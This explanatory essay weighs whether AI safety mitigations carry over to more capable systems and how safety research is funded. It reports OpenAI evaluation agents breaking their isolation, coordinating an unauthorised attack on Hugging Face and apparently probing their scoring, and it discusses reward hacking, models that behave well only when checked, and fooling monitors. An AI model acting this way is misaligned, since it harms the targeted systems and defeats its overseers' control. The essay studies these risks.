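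*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) used a model with 0.5 billion parameters to label preferences for training models with 7 and 14 billion. On discussions of subjects such as baking and philosophy, an automatic judge preferred the trained models to their starting versions 56.6% of the time on average, compared with 53.9% for models trained on human labels. The method is useful for developers who want to spend less on labelling, but the result provides little evidence about superhuman models, because people can judge advice about baking well themselves.

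### Evidence from outside the tests

Researchers found much of the misconduct described here by reading models' reasoning. OpenAI has since reported that reasoning is harder to monitor in GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026. If a model's reasoning reveals less, a low rate of detected misconduct is weaker evidence that the model behaves well, so results from tests that rely on reading the reasoning may no longer be comparable between older and newer models.

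Real incidents are less artificial than tests. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being evaluated for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), the evaluation's roughly 1,200 agents were supposed to be isolated from each other but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR judged that the agents' main aim seemed to be to understand how the evaluation was scored.

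The incident began inside a test, so it doesn't clearly show how the agents behave in ordinary use. But the target was a real company, and the attack wasn't an authorised part of the evaluation. The agents' interest in the scoring also resembles reward hacking, though that doesn't show that their training caused the attack in the way Anthropic's experiment would suggest.

Because the agents were in contact, one agent's decision could influence hundreds of others, so 700 out of 1,200 does not establish a 58% failure rate for agents of this kind. Most tests of safety training examine one agent at a time and would miss this effect. The evaluation also had no comparison group with different safety training, so it doesn't show how much better or worse other agents would have behaved.

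## Why researchers disagree about transfer

Researchers can accept all of these results and still disagree about whether present methods will work on much more capable systems. Some expect later systems to be scaled-up versions of current ones, which would make the methods that work now the best candidates. Others expect those methods to fail once a system can tell when it is being supervised. Some think that certain weaknesses, especially to adversarial attack, may remain at any level of capability. Others hold that reducing present harm is worthwhile whether or not the methods transfer, and that institutions matter more than how a model behaves. These positions are more compatible than they look, and the main dispute is over whether tests will still give warning before a method fails.

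Part of the disagreement is about what "alignment" means. According to *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026), researchers often differ over what they are trying to align, as well as how it should behave. Alignment improves with capability almost by definition if it means reliably carrying out users' tasks, but even a perfect record on tasks isn't enough to show that a system is aligned if alignment concerns the aims behind its behaviour.

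### Larger versions of today's systems

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Barak (2025) argued that future systems will be, to a significant extent, scaled-up versions of current models, and that researchers can therefore develop and test safety methods on the models they have. He also doubted that approaches with no sign of working now would succeed later.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's version of the argument in more detail:

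1. Developers will keep building leading systems in broadly the present way, by putting more computing power and data into learning and search.
2. General capabilities will rise fairly smoothly as computing power, data and research effort increase, without large jumps.
3. Developers can therefore test their safety methods at each step, and find mistaken assumptions before they take the next one.

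On these premises, a safety plan only has to address abilities that could plausibly arise over the next several increases in scale. Shah and colleagues leave the novel risks of superintelligence to later work. Their second premise doesn't limit the speed of progress in calendar time. If AI systems automate AI research, developers might have very little time to react.

The evidence for smooth general progress is fairly good. Shah and colleagues cite a study that predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of that model's computing power. They also searched for tasks where accuracy had jumped from chance to above 90% in one step, and found only a few.

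Smooth progress on the steps of a task can produce a sudden jump in how often the whole task is completed. An agent that gets each step of a 50-step plan right 90% of the time will complete the plan about 0.5% of the time, which rises to about 60% if it gets each step right 99% of the time. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the measure that jumps is often the one that matters, and that researchers may identify a smoother measure only afterwards.

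As models become more capable, a mitigation may keep working, start working or work less well. Adversarial training helped both small and large models. On one test, asking models to avoid stereotypes worked only in larger ones. Masking names prevented a smaller share of identifications by newer models. All three patterns are compatible with continuity. Under continuity, a given method may still stop working, but developers who keep measuring its effect should see it weaken before it fails completely.

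Future systems may also resemble present ones less than it seems, because an agent differs from a chatbot in more than scale. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that alignment methods aimed at plain language models are unlikely to generalise to agents built on them, although it grants that the size of the difference remains unclear. The results on browser agents and tool use support this, but the loss of effectiveness varies widely between models and tests.

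This position would be weaker if a method held up through several generations of systems and then failed completely in the next, with no decline in earlier tests. A move to a different way of building AI would also weaken it, and Shah and colleagues say they would then have to fundamentally rethink their approach. They are less worried about progress stalling, since that would also reduce the danger.

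### Good conduct only where someone checks

The argument that today's mitigations won't carry over to more capable systems starts from a difference between competence and good conduct. Suppose flawed training data has taught a programming model a wrong rule for leap years and a habit of telling users that work is finished when it isn't. The wrong rule makes programs crash or print impossible dates, so a model trying to make them work has a reason to find the error even without a supervisor. The false assurances don't stop any program from running, so the habit can last until a person notices it and trains the model out of it.

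Some researchers argue that capabilities generalise further than alignment because almost every task rewards competence, while only deliberate supervision rewards good conduct. On this view, a capable, well-behaved model will probably remain capable in an unfamiliar setting but may stop behaving well.

Supervision also has gaps. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) describes alignment as the gap between the true objective and the proxy developers use in training, and argues that more capable models can exploit subtler gaps. In its example, a driving model trained to imitate people may improve its average score by predicting routine journeys more accurately, even while it responds less safely to rare hazards.

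The argument becomes much more worrying if a model can tell when someone is checking. Suppose that a shortcut adds 1 point to a model's training score on a task, that a person who catches it deducts 10 points, and that people check 20% of tasks. A model that can't tell which tasks people check would change its average score by

$$0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 10 = -1.2$$

if it always took the shortcut, so training discourages the shortcut. A model that can tell will take it only on the other 80% of tasks, and gain 0.8 points on average. More checking shrinks that gain but doesn't reverse it while some tasks remain recognisably unchecked.

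Anthropic's experiment on reward hacking fits this account well, because chat-style safety training corrected the model's behavior only in chats. The training may have corrected little beyond the behavior it covered, which would explain the result even if the model hid nothing.

Other results suggest that good behaviour can generalise quite far. More varied safety training fixed Anthropic's model, and OpenAI's training against covert actions carried over to unfamiliar tests. When Wen and Li told models not to identify anyone, the models that obeyed were mostly the more capable ones.

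Researchers who expect mitigations to stop working in more capable systems can reply that a model that recognises tests would produce the same good results. This reply has some merit. If a sound model passes a test 95% of the time and a faulty model that recognises the test passes 90% of the time, a pass raises the odds that the model is sound by a factor of only 1.06. If the faulty model couldn't recognise the test and passed 30% of the time, the factor would be about 3.2. But the reply also makes their position hard to refute, because both good and bad results are consistent with it.

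In a better test, researchers could train models of several sizes to misbehave only when a cue suggests that nobody is checking. They could then give the models ordinary safety training without that cue and see whether the misbehavior also disappears when the cue is present. If it did, and more completely in the larger models, the case that mitigations stop carrying over to more capable systems would be much weaker.

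Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) reports that in summer 2026, swarms of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face and OpenAI itself without alerting humans. These incidents don't settle the disagreement. They are strong evidence that capable agents can violate their developer's limits, but much weaker evidence that they can keep doing so undetected, because investigators reconstructed much of what happened.

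### Overseers that can be fooled

Supervision can fail even if the model doesn't recognise it. FAR.AI, the non-profit behind the attack on superhuman Go programs, argues in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that most plans for aligning advanced AI share one weakness. They rely on helper systems to train or check the main system, such as a reward model that stands in for a human judge. FAR.AI's best guess was that an attacker with moderate resources could exploit any current machine learning system that does a non-trivial task. When a helper's scores guide the main system's training, as a reward model's do, the training itself acts as an attack on the helper.

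An overseer therefore has to be more reliable than an ordinary filter. Suppose a reward model badly overrates one answer in 100,000. Over 10 million training answers, it would make about 100 such mistakes, and the model being trained would learn to produce more answers like the overrated ones.

FAR.AI rated several kinds of plan by how easily the main system could exploit its helper and how strongly training would push it to. It calls the ratings subjective:

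| Plan | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, where AI helps people judge work they couldn't judge alone | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating examples of good behaviour | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Amplification, where an imitation-trained model consults copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
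| Auditing tools that only inspect or test the model | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Imitation carries less risk because it trains the model only to match examples, but it also limits the model to roughly human performance. An auditing tool is fairly safe if developers use it once, at the end. But if they change the training after each failed audit and try again, they are in effect searching for a model that passes.

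FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance that adversarial robustness will be solved before transformative AI (AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution), a 45% chance that it will be solved afterwards, and a 35% chance that it never will be. It counted robustness as solved if attackers can't in practice exploit a system to cause a catastrophe, even if they might still trick it into a bad trade. These estimates imply an 80% chance that, even by this low standard, the AI helpers supervising the first transformative systems will still be vulnerable.

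Researchers who hope for a later solution point to larger budgets, AI systems that do research, and the history of cryptography. Codebreakers kept defeating new ciphers for decades, but experts still believe that AES, a standard adopted in 2001, is secure in practice. Skeptics respond that the same advances help attackers, and that people can be manipulated despite their general intelligence.

The odds date from March 2023, and later evidence is mixed. Adapted attacks broke most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, and defended Go programs still lost to new adversaries. But Anthropic's classifiers seem to have become harder to get past, which matters if "solved" is defined by what is practical. The evidence on overseers is less encouraging, since even the broadest training that Tamber and colleagues gave a reward model left it open to some attacks.

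FAR.AI also proposed predicting whether the problem will go away by comparing how fast robustness and capability improve with scale. The gap between them will widen if robustness improves more slowly, and should eventually close if it improves faster. Howe and colleagues later made some of these measurements and found that size alone didn't reliably protect models. Scale alone therefore doesn't look likely to solve the problem, but the models they tested were small and most of the tasks were simple.

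A long training run against a learned overseer would be a more direct test. If the overseer's scores and independent human ratings both kept rising, even for very capable models, that would seriously weaken the argument. The danger also depends on which mistakes the overseer makes. In FAR.AI's example, stickers on road signs can fool a self-driving car's reward model into favouring endless trips around the block, which would be a nuisance but not deadly, because the model still heavily penalises crashes.

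### Protection outside the model

A person who misses out on a job interview because of a biased model is harmed now, so a mitigation that prevents this is worth having even if it doesn't work on the next model. Only evidence that the mitigation fails in current use could refute this argument, not results about transfer. An adjustment for equalised odds did fail in this way in specialised heart units.

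*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found eight types of risk. The largest group of papers dealt with noisy data and outliers, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour such as systems resisting correction. About two-thirds of the papers proposed or tested concrete mitigations, and very few dealt explicitly with human extinction (Kasirzadeh, *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, 2025). The review argues that AI safety should be open to people with different reasons for working on it, partly because near-term and long-term research share problems such as adversarial robustness.

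That is a sensible case for a broad field, but shared problems may still need different solutions, and counting papers can't show which methods transfer. The search ended in November 2023, before most work on agents was published. Its use of the term "robust" probably skewed the results towards papers on noisy data, and it excluded the online forums where much of the debate about advanced AI takes place.

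In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make the stronger claim that AI is a tool people can keep under control without technical breakthroughs. They expect its economic and social effects to take decades, partly because organisations are cautious when the stakes are high. They note that most tools for predicting crime or insurance risk still use simple, decades-old statistical methods. For catastrophic risks they recommend resilience, broadly making society better able to withstand and recover from harm. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* presents investment in resilience as a less restrictive alternative to limits on what AI companies may release.

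The privacy results support part of this, because an agent can't disclose information that software never gave it. But protections outside the agent can fail against capable systems, as the isolation of OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face incident. That incident began inside an AI company, and caution in courts and insurance companies offers little protection from agents there.

*Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (Naam, 2026) argues that broad access to AI makes society more resilient because it gives defenders better tools. Naam says he would reconsider if he believed that a model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. But confidence in protections outside the model should weaken on less extreme evidence, for example if agents repeatedly escaped restrictions that experienced security staff had judged sound.

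### Where the positions meet

A researcher can expect more capable systems to be continuous with today's and also expect them to remain vulnerable to attack, since scaled-up versions of present systems may well inherit this weakness. Barak holds both views to some extent. He warns against leaving robustness for an automated AI researcher to solve, because that researcher would itself read web pages and install software that attackers could tamper with.

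People in all four camps can also support defences around the model. Shah and colleagues want a second line of defence that treats the model as an untrusted insider, with monitoring and limits on access. FAR.AI recommends isolating the main system from its helpers. Barak thinks detecting misuse matters more than refusing it, because someone who wants a forbidden answer has to get past a refusal only once but has to avoid detection every time. If each of a hundred attempts had an independent 5% chance of getting past the refusal, at least one would succeed 99.4% of the time, and an independent 5% chance of detection per attempt would give the same probability of being detected at least once. Detection helps only if someone acts on the alarms and false alarms are rare enough to investigate.

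Monitors are often AI models too, so they can be fooled in the same way as other AI helpers. Shah and colleagues advise caution about using a monitor's verdicts in training, because the main system might learn to hide bad behaviour rather than stop it. FAR.AI gives much the same advice. Adding a second monitor helps only if it makes different mistakes. If two monitors each miss 10% of misconduct, 1% gets past both when their errors are unrelated, but 10% does when they miss the same cases. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines whether alignment techniques fail independently or together.

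Outside defences also can't replace a well-behaved system in every role. Shah and colleagues expect AI systems to take over much of the work of aligning their successors. Monitoring may stop a misaligned system from doing severe damage, but it can't make the system use its full ability on research that people struggle to verify. Anyone who expects AI to do alignment research therefore still needs training methods that carry over to more capable systems.

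The views that hardest to reconcile are that change will be continuous and that there will be a break, but both could be partly right. Capabilities might rise smoothly until models recognise most tests. Methods that had seemed to work might then fail without any visible change in test results. Developers would still have some warning if they tracked how often models of each size recognised a test, as well as how often they passed it.

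## What the evidence implies for research funding

Funders have to choose projects before researchers settle these disagreements. The largest disclosed sums now go to work on advanced systems, and critics have complained since at least 2023 that too little goes to present harms. A grant's value depends only partly on whether the method it funds will carry over. If later systems will do little extra harm, a patch for one current model can be the best use of the money. A funder who expects much greater harm later should give more weight to methods that last and to tests that show which ones do.

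### Who pays for what

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, is one of the largest funders of AI safety. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) forecasts that the organisation's commitments in 2026 will be about six times those in 2024. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, supports Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

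Not all of the money pays for research on mitigations, because the totals include security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations). According to MATS's fellowship description, *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, the technical AI safety team made a little over $150 million in grants in 2025, out of a total of $351 million.

The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund backed by companies, charities and several governments. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications to the first round. Its *Our priority research areas* gives the fund's aims as preventing AI systems from endangering collective security, even if they try to, and designing systems that don't try. Neither aim mentions bias or personal privacy.

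The US National Science Foundation has partnered with Amazon to fund research on fairness and with Open Philanthropy to fund research on safe learning systems.

| Funder | Amount | When | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $168 million | 2024 | Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | 2025 | The same |
| Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion expected | 2026 | The same |
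| Alignment Project | Over £27 million | First round | Mitigations for risks from misaligned AI |
| National Science Foundation and Amazon | Up to $20 million | Three years from 2019 | Fairness in AI |
| National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy | $10.9 million | First awards, 2023 | Safe learning systems |
| OpenAI | $7.5 million | February 2026 | Independent alignment research |

Companies rarely disclose what they spend on their own safety research, so the table probably omits much of the total. OpenAI's $7.5 million went to the Alignment Project to support research that would matter even if today's leading methods don't scale, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. OpenAI and Anthropic are also providing up to £200 million in model credits and access for a British biosecurity programme, according to techUK's *Budget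 Bytes* (2026). Credits may cost the companies much less than their face value.

Some of these amounts overlap. OpenAI's gift is part of the Alignment Project's £27 million, so adding the two rows would count it twice. Funders also support the same organisations. For example, FAR.AI secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025 from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and others (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). The subjects overlap too, since a grant for adversarial robustness could count as security, alignment or ordinary machine learning.

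The topics of published papers don't closely match how funding is distributed. Papers on noisy data and outliers were the largest group in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review, although its counts stop in 2023.

The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* says that a programme similar to its first funding round is unlikely in 2026, although an earlier notice had promised a new round that summer. In October 2026 the British government pledged another £120 million for the institute, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute also tests models before release, so only part of that money may go to grants.

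### The complaint that present harms get too little

Parmy Olson argued in a 2023 Bloomberg column that groups working on present harms got a fraction of the money that went to work on existential risk. European Digital Rights, a network that campaigned on facial recognition and biased algorithms, had about $2.2 million a year. The AI Now Institute had less than $1 million. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute had announced a $25 million grant programme, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI had received $11.4 million from Open Philanthropy.

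The comparison mixes yearly budgets with multi-year grants. The $11.4 million covered five years, so it came to about $2.3 million a year, which is close to the budget of European Digital Rights. Olson also compared advocacy groups mostly with funders and research centres, and left out fairness research at universities and companies. Her general point about philanthropy still looks right, since she cites an estimate that Open Philanthropy alone had spent nearly half a billion dollars on risks from advanced AI.

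Coefficient Giving's later growth has probably widened the gap, though there are no comparable figures for groups that work on present harms. Coefficient Giving does fund some work closer to those groups' concerns. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes one such call, worth $10–30 million, for research and policy on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, particularly in poorer countries. That is at most about 3% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

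Funding decisions depend on what the next grant would achieve in each field. A large gap between budgets doesn't prove that the money is in the wrong place. Even if fairness research had ten times the budget of alignment research, the next grant might still do more good in fairness.

### The money expected from AI companies

That comparison may soon change, because staff at AI companies are about to become rich. ChinaTalk estimates Western philanthropy for AI safety at $250–600 million a year and predicts well over $1 billion by next year, after Anthropic and OpenAI go public. The current estimate already looks low beside Coefficient Giving's own forecast for 2026. Coefficient Giving also expects new donors but says it is unclear how much they will give and when.

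More money won't help much without people who can spend it well. In *The Flood*, Leicht warns that political donors will find only a few established AI safety groups in Washington and will either overfund them or hold back. Research may have the same problem. In *Project Tailwind*, its search for people to found new AI safety organisations, Coefficient Giving describes talent as the bottleneck.

The Alignment Project's experience partly conflicts with this. It funded 60 of more than 800 applications and turned down about two-fifths of the 101 that reached the shortlist. Some of the rejected proposals may have been weak, but 466 institutions applied, so plenty of researchers seem willing to do this work if someone pays. Experienced people who can lead or judge projects may be scarcer. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its growth.

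If new donors do arrive, a funder with money today should be wary of projects that those donors would support in a year. There is a stronger case for training researchers and setting up organisations now, because both take time and more money later can't make up for a late start.

### An estimate for a single grant

A simple estimate makes the choice easier to argue about. Let a grant's value be

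$$V = N + P \times T \times S \times C$$

where

- $N$ is the harm that the grant averts now, beyond what others would have averted;
- $P$ is the chance that the problem persists in later systems;
- $T$ is the chance that the method transfers to them, if the problem does persist;
- $S$ is the harm that the method would then avert;
- $C$ is the share of this progress that would not have happened without the grant.

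Consider three grants of equal size. One pays for a patch that reduces bias in a single model. Another pays for research to make differential privacy cheaper. The last pays for a test of whether a mitigation carries over across model sizes, with an untreated control at each size. All the numbers are invented, and the units of harm are arbitrary:

| | Debiasing patch | Cheaper differential privacy | Transfer test |
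|---|---|---|---|
| Harm averted now, $N$ | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| Problem persists, $P$ | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Method transfers, $T$ | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Later stakes, $S$ | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Would not happen anyway, $C$ | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Later value, $P \times T \times S \times C$ | 2 | 18 | 27 |
| Total value, $V$ | 14 | 20 | 27 |

The patch helps immediately but almost never works on the next model. The differential privacy theorem will still hold, but the savings may not persist in larger models and the guarantee may not cover all of a person's data. The test prevents harm only when developers use its result to drop methods that don't transfer and rely on ones that do. That prevented harm is its later stakes, and its $T$ is the chance that the result still applies to later models.

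The ranking depends most on the later stakes. If they are a fifth as large, the patch is worth 12.4, differential privacy 5.6 and the test 5.4, so the order reverses completely. The patch ranks first once the later stakes fall to just under half of the values in the table. Someone might choose low values for reasons that don't depend on whether the patch transfers, such as expecting AI's effects to spread slowly, trusting protections outside the model, or giving priority to people being harmed today.

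Other changes can also reorder the grants. If the patch had a 40% chance of transferring, its value would rise to 28 and it would narrowly come first. If a company would probably run and publish the transfer test anyway, so that $C$ fell from 0.7 to 0.3, the test's value would drop to 11.5 and it would come last.

The estimate does not account for whether anyone will use the result. Developers of leading language models have mostly avoided differential privacy in pretraining, and a cheaper version would be worth 11 instead of 20 if half of them still rejected it. A patch can also do harm if someone reuses it carelessly. For example, a fixed bonus for Black names would have a negative later value if the next model already favoured those names.

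### Where the numbers could come from

Researchers can estimate $P$ by using capability correlations to check whether a failure becomes rarer as models improve, but they need controlled tests to estimate $T$. The two numbers are easy to confuse, and multiplying their separate averages can give a badly wrong result.

Suppose two futures are equally likely. In one, later systems resemble present ones, the problem has a 40% chance of persisting, and the method has an 80% chance of working. In the other, later systems are very different, the problem certainly persists, and the method has a 10% chance of working. The chance that the problem persists and the method works is 32% in the first future and 10% in the second, which averages to 21%. A funder who instead multiplied the average chance of persistence, 70%, by the average chance of success, 45%, would get 31.5%. That overrates the grant by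 half because the method is more likely to work in the future where the problem is less likely to persist.

The value of a transfer test depends on how uncertain people are beforehand. Suppose that a developer can choose between a new method, worth 100 if it transfers and nothing if it doesn't, and a fallback worth 50. If the new method has a 40% chance of transferring, its expected value is 40 and the developer chooses the fallback. A test that settled the matter would raise the expected value to

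$$0.4 \times 100 + 0.6 \times 50 = 70$$

so the test is worth 20. If the method had a 5% or a 95% chance of transferring, the same test would be worth only 2.5, because its result would seldom change the decision.

The evidence favours funding tests on questions where informed people disagree. Adversarial training in language models with far more than 12 billion parameters and varied safety training for agents are both good candidates. Another demonstration that a debiasing patch fails on a different model would be less useful.

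Testing whether a mitigation works in a large model is expensive because someone has to train copies of the model without it. A philanthropic funder could pay for this with moderately sized models. For the largest models, a company could provide the copies trained without the mitigation, which might be more useful to outside researchers than credits to use the finished product.

### Safety work that also speeds up capability

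A grant can make AI more powerful as well as safer. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes several ways this can happen with research on alignment, which it defines as how far AI systems act as their developers intend. Training with human feedback made GPT-4 more useful, so customers may have paid more for it, and OpenAI could then spend more on its next model. Research on how networks work internally has also helped people design models that handle longer texts.

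Some applicants may describe capability research as safety research. Guest and colleagues think this is most likely when a funder gives out large sums through a programme with a broad or vague purpose. Their warning matters more now that one grantmaker expects to commit over $1 billion in a year and that its typical grant needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Faster decisions have advantages, but they leave less time to notice that a project would mostly make models more capable.

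The estimate can subtract a term for the harm from faster progress. This term is probably small for most grants. Guest and colleagues acknowledge that an accidental insight from a safety project may not add much, because many well-funded companies are already trying to build more capable systems.

The three families of mitigation also differ in how they affect models' general ability. Adversarial training of image networks and differential privacy both tend to make models less capable, so neither is likely to speed up the field by much. Training models to follow instructions is a harder case, because a model that gets better at following requests to avoid bias may also get better at everything else users ask for. A funder could ask applicants to measure the effect on both general ability and safety, and to explain why the work would reduce risk more than it raises usefulness.

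A mitigation can also backfire by making a system just safe enough to sell. Guest and colleagues call this a dangerous valley. Suppose that releasing a system brings benefits of 8, of which the developer keeps 5, and that an accident would do 100 in harm, of which the developer bears 20:

| Chance of an accident | Developer's expected gain | Everyone's expected gain | Does the developer release it? |
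|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −1 | −22 | No |
| 20% | 1 | −12 | Yes |
| 5% | 4 | 3 | Yes |

Partial transfer isn't always better than none. In a hypothetical case, a mitigation that cuts the risk from 30% to 20% leads to a release that leaves everyone worse off on balance, while one that cuts it to 5% is clearly good. A regulator with the power to block the release at 20% would remove the problem without any reduction in safety research.

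Even without a conflict of interest, a developer who mistakenly believes that an old fix still works can do similar damage. Guest and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely say whether a method will remain helpful as systems become more capable. Funders could make that a condition of a grant at very little cost.

### Work that companies would pay for anyway

Many robustness failures cost AI companies money. Customers won't let an agent read their email if a stranger's message can take control of the agent, and Anthropic's newer models resist such attacks considerably better than its older ones. A grant for the same work might only replace money that a company would have spent, which would lower $C$ in the estimate. A method with $P = 0.9$, $T = 0.7$ and $S = 100$ has a later value of 44 if $C$ is 0.7, but only 6.3 if $C$ is 0.1.

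Guest and colleagues advise governments and foundations to favour work that reduces large-scale risks more than it increases usefulness. Companies have reasons to neglect such work. Competitors may overtake a firm that slows down, usefulness is easier to measure than risk, and much of the harm from an accident would fall on other people.

Their argument is about large-scale accidents and misuse, but the last reason applies to some present harms too. A rejected job applicant doesn't choose the employer's software, and a person whose address appears in training data may never have used the model that reveals it. Neither can punish the developer by taking their business elsewhere. Lawsuits and bad publicity give companies some incentive to protect these people, though probably a weaker one than the threat of losing customers.

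So research funding doesn't divide neatly into private money for present risks and public money for future ones. Work on prompt injection, a present risk, has strong commercial backing. Covert bias against a dialect is also a present risk, but few customers will notice it. Companies have even less commercial reason to publish evidence that a mitigation stops working on larger models, especially if they sell that mitigation.

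This advice has two qualifications. A funder with a small budget can limit itself to work that nobody else would support, but one with a very large budget will run out of such projects and may reasonably turn to others, as Guest and colleagues point out. Also, a project isn't a good grant just because it is neglected. Independent AI safety groups in China have almost no money, according to ChinaTalk, but Chinese law makes it hard for foreign funders to support them.

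### Methods that fail together

The estimate treats each grant separately, although developers usually combine several methods. A new method adds less if it fails under the same conditions as the others. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai extend the point about overlapping monitors to ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together in one in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but in 10% of cases if their failures always coincide.

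In practice, methods probably share some causes of failure but not all. Suppose three methods each fail 10% of the time. Half of each method's failures come from one shared condition, such as a model that recognises tests, which occurs 5% of the time and defeats all three. The other failures are independent. All three methods then fail together about 5.01% of the time, almost entirely because of the shared condition.

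A fourth method of the same kind would reduce this to about 5.00%. A method that fails half the time, but for unrelated reasons, would reduce it to 2.5%. The funder should choose the less reliable method, even though it would rank last if each method were tested alone.

Dung and Mai checked seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail. Training on human feedback, training on AI feedback and weak-to-strong training shared almost all their weaknesses. All three depend on the usual way of building language models, and on the assumption that judging an answer is easier than producing one. Six of the seven techniques could fail if models generalise from safety training in dangerous ways.

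Two other techniques complemented each other better. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge, which might expose deception but would fail if the systems colluded. Representation engineering, which edits a model's internal activity, doesn't depend on the systems being honest with each other, but a system that became deceptive early on might trick it. Dung and Mai want more research on combining the two. They also see promise in Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals, although it would probably be much less capable than ordinary models. This loss of capability is an example of a "safety tax", meaning what developers must give up to make a system safe.

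The paper frames the question usefully, but its ratings are judgements, not measurements, and some are inconsistent. Its summary table lists iterated amplification, in which people break tasks into parts for AI systems, as not at risk from deception or collusion, although the text says the technique may be prone to both. Funders therefore shouldn't choose between two grants because of a one-cross difference in the table.

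Still, the reasoning applies well beyond the seven techniques. Differential privacy fails if a developer chooses the wrong unit as a record, and access limits fail if someone forgets to restrict a source of information. Neither failure depends on how a model generalises from safety training. A funder who already supports several kinds of safety training should therefore value these two methods more than their separate test results would suggest. Likewise, a funder who supports only mathematical privacy research would gain from supporting work on model behaviour.

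Current grants support some variety of researchers and approaches. The Alignment Project's first round included economists and physicists, as well as LawZero, the non-profit developing Scientist AI, according to the UK AI Security Institute. Very large grants reduce that variety if one organisation's assumptions shape much of the field. Coefficient Giving's plans for Resolution and Redwood Research alone come to more than $230 million. Concentrating funding this way may be worthwhile, because large teams can run experiments that small ones can't afford, but it makes independent checks of their methods more valuable.

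### Whether distant risks distract people from present ones

Another objection is that talk of catastrophe distracts from the people AI already harms. Political scientists at the University of Zurich tested this in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. SciTechDaily's *Today's AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds* (2025) reports that some participants read headlines that described AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about present harms such as discrimination, or about AI's benefits.

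The headlines about catastrophe made people more afraid of it but no less concerned about present harms. In every group, people remained more worried about problems like biased decisions and job losses than about the end of humanity. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, in which each person has a fixed amount of worry to divide.

The experiments address the worry about public opinion better than they address Olson's complaint about budgets. A foundation that spends a million dollars on alignment can't spend the same money on fairness, and a politician with time for one AI bill might neglect bias even if voters still care about it. The participants were also members of the public who read a few headlines, not officials or donors who had heard the same arguments for years.

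Budgets aren't always fixed. Coefficient Giving says it is increasing its spending on global health and farm animal welfare in 2026, as well as on AI. New donors who care only about advanced AI may never have considered giving to a digital rights group, in which case their gifts take no money from it. But the organizations they fund could still hurt the group by hiring its best technical staff at higher salaries.

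### If AI systems do the mitigation research

Grants for mitigation research may soon fund much more work, or be much less necessary. In the August 2026 study *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, AI systems developed mitigations for ten known failures, though it is unclear whether these would still work after much more training.

If automation cuts the cost of a debiasing patch to a tenth, the money that once bought one patch worth 14 buys ten, worth 140 in total. But developers have access to the same tools. If they would have made nine of the ten patches anyway, the grant adds only one patch, worth 14. Cheaper research therefore strengthens the case for grants mainly where nobody else has a reason to do the work, for example on an openly available model that small clinics use and no company maintains.

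Automated research also makes good tests more important. Suppose a human team proposed 20 mitigations, half of which would carry over to larger models. A test that passes 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones would let through nine good and one bad. If automated researchers proposed 200, of which only ten would carry over, the same test would let through nine good and 19 bad, so about two-thirds of the mitigations that passed would be useless on larger models.

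A test that wrongly passed only 1% of bad mitigations would let through about two instead of 19. But automated researchers could learn to pass the test without fixing the failure, especially if they try thousands of variations and keep the ones that score highest. Testers would need some models and prompts that the researchers never see. Paying an independent group to build these and keep them secret could be one of the better uses of a grant, since the developer of a mitigation has little reason to make its own test harder.

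Automation would help least with failures that nobody has described yet. People had already found the ten failures in the August study and worked out how to recognise them. Hofmann and colleagues found covert dialect prejudice only by looking beyond direct questions. An AI system might learn to make such discoveries too, but success at repairing known failures is weak evidence that it can.
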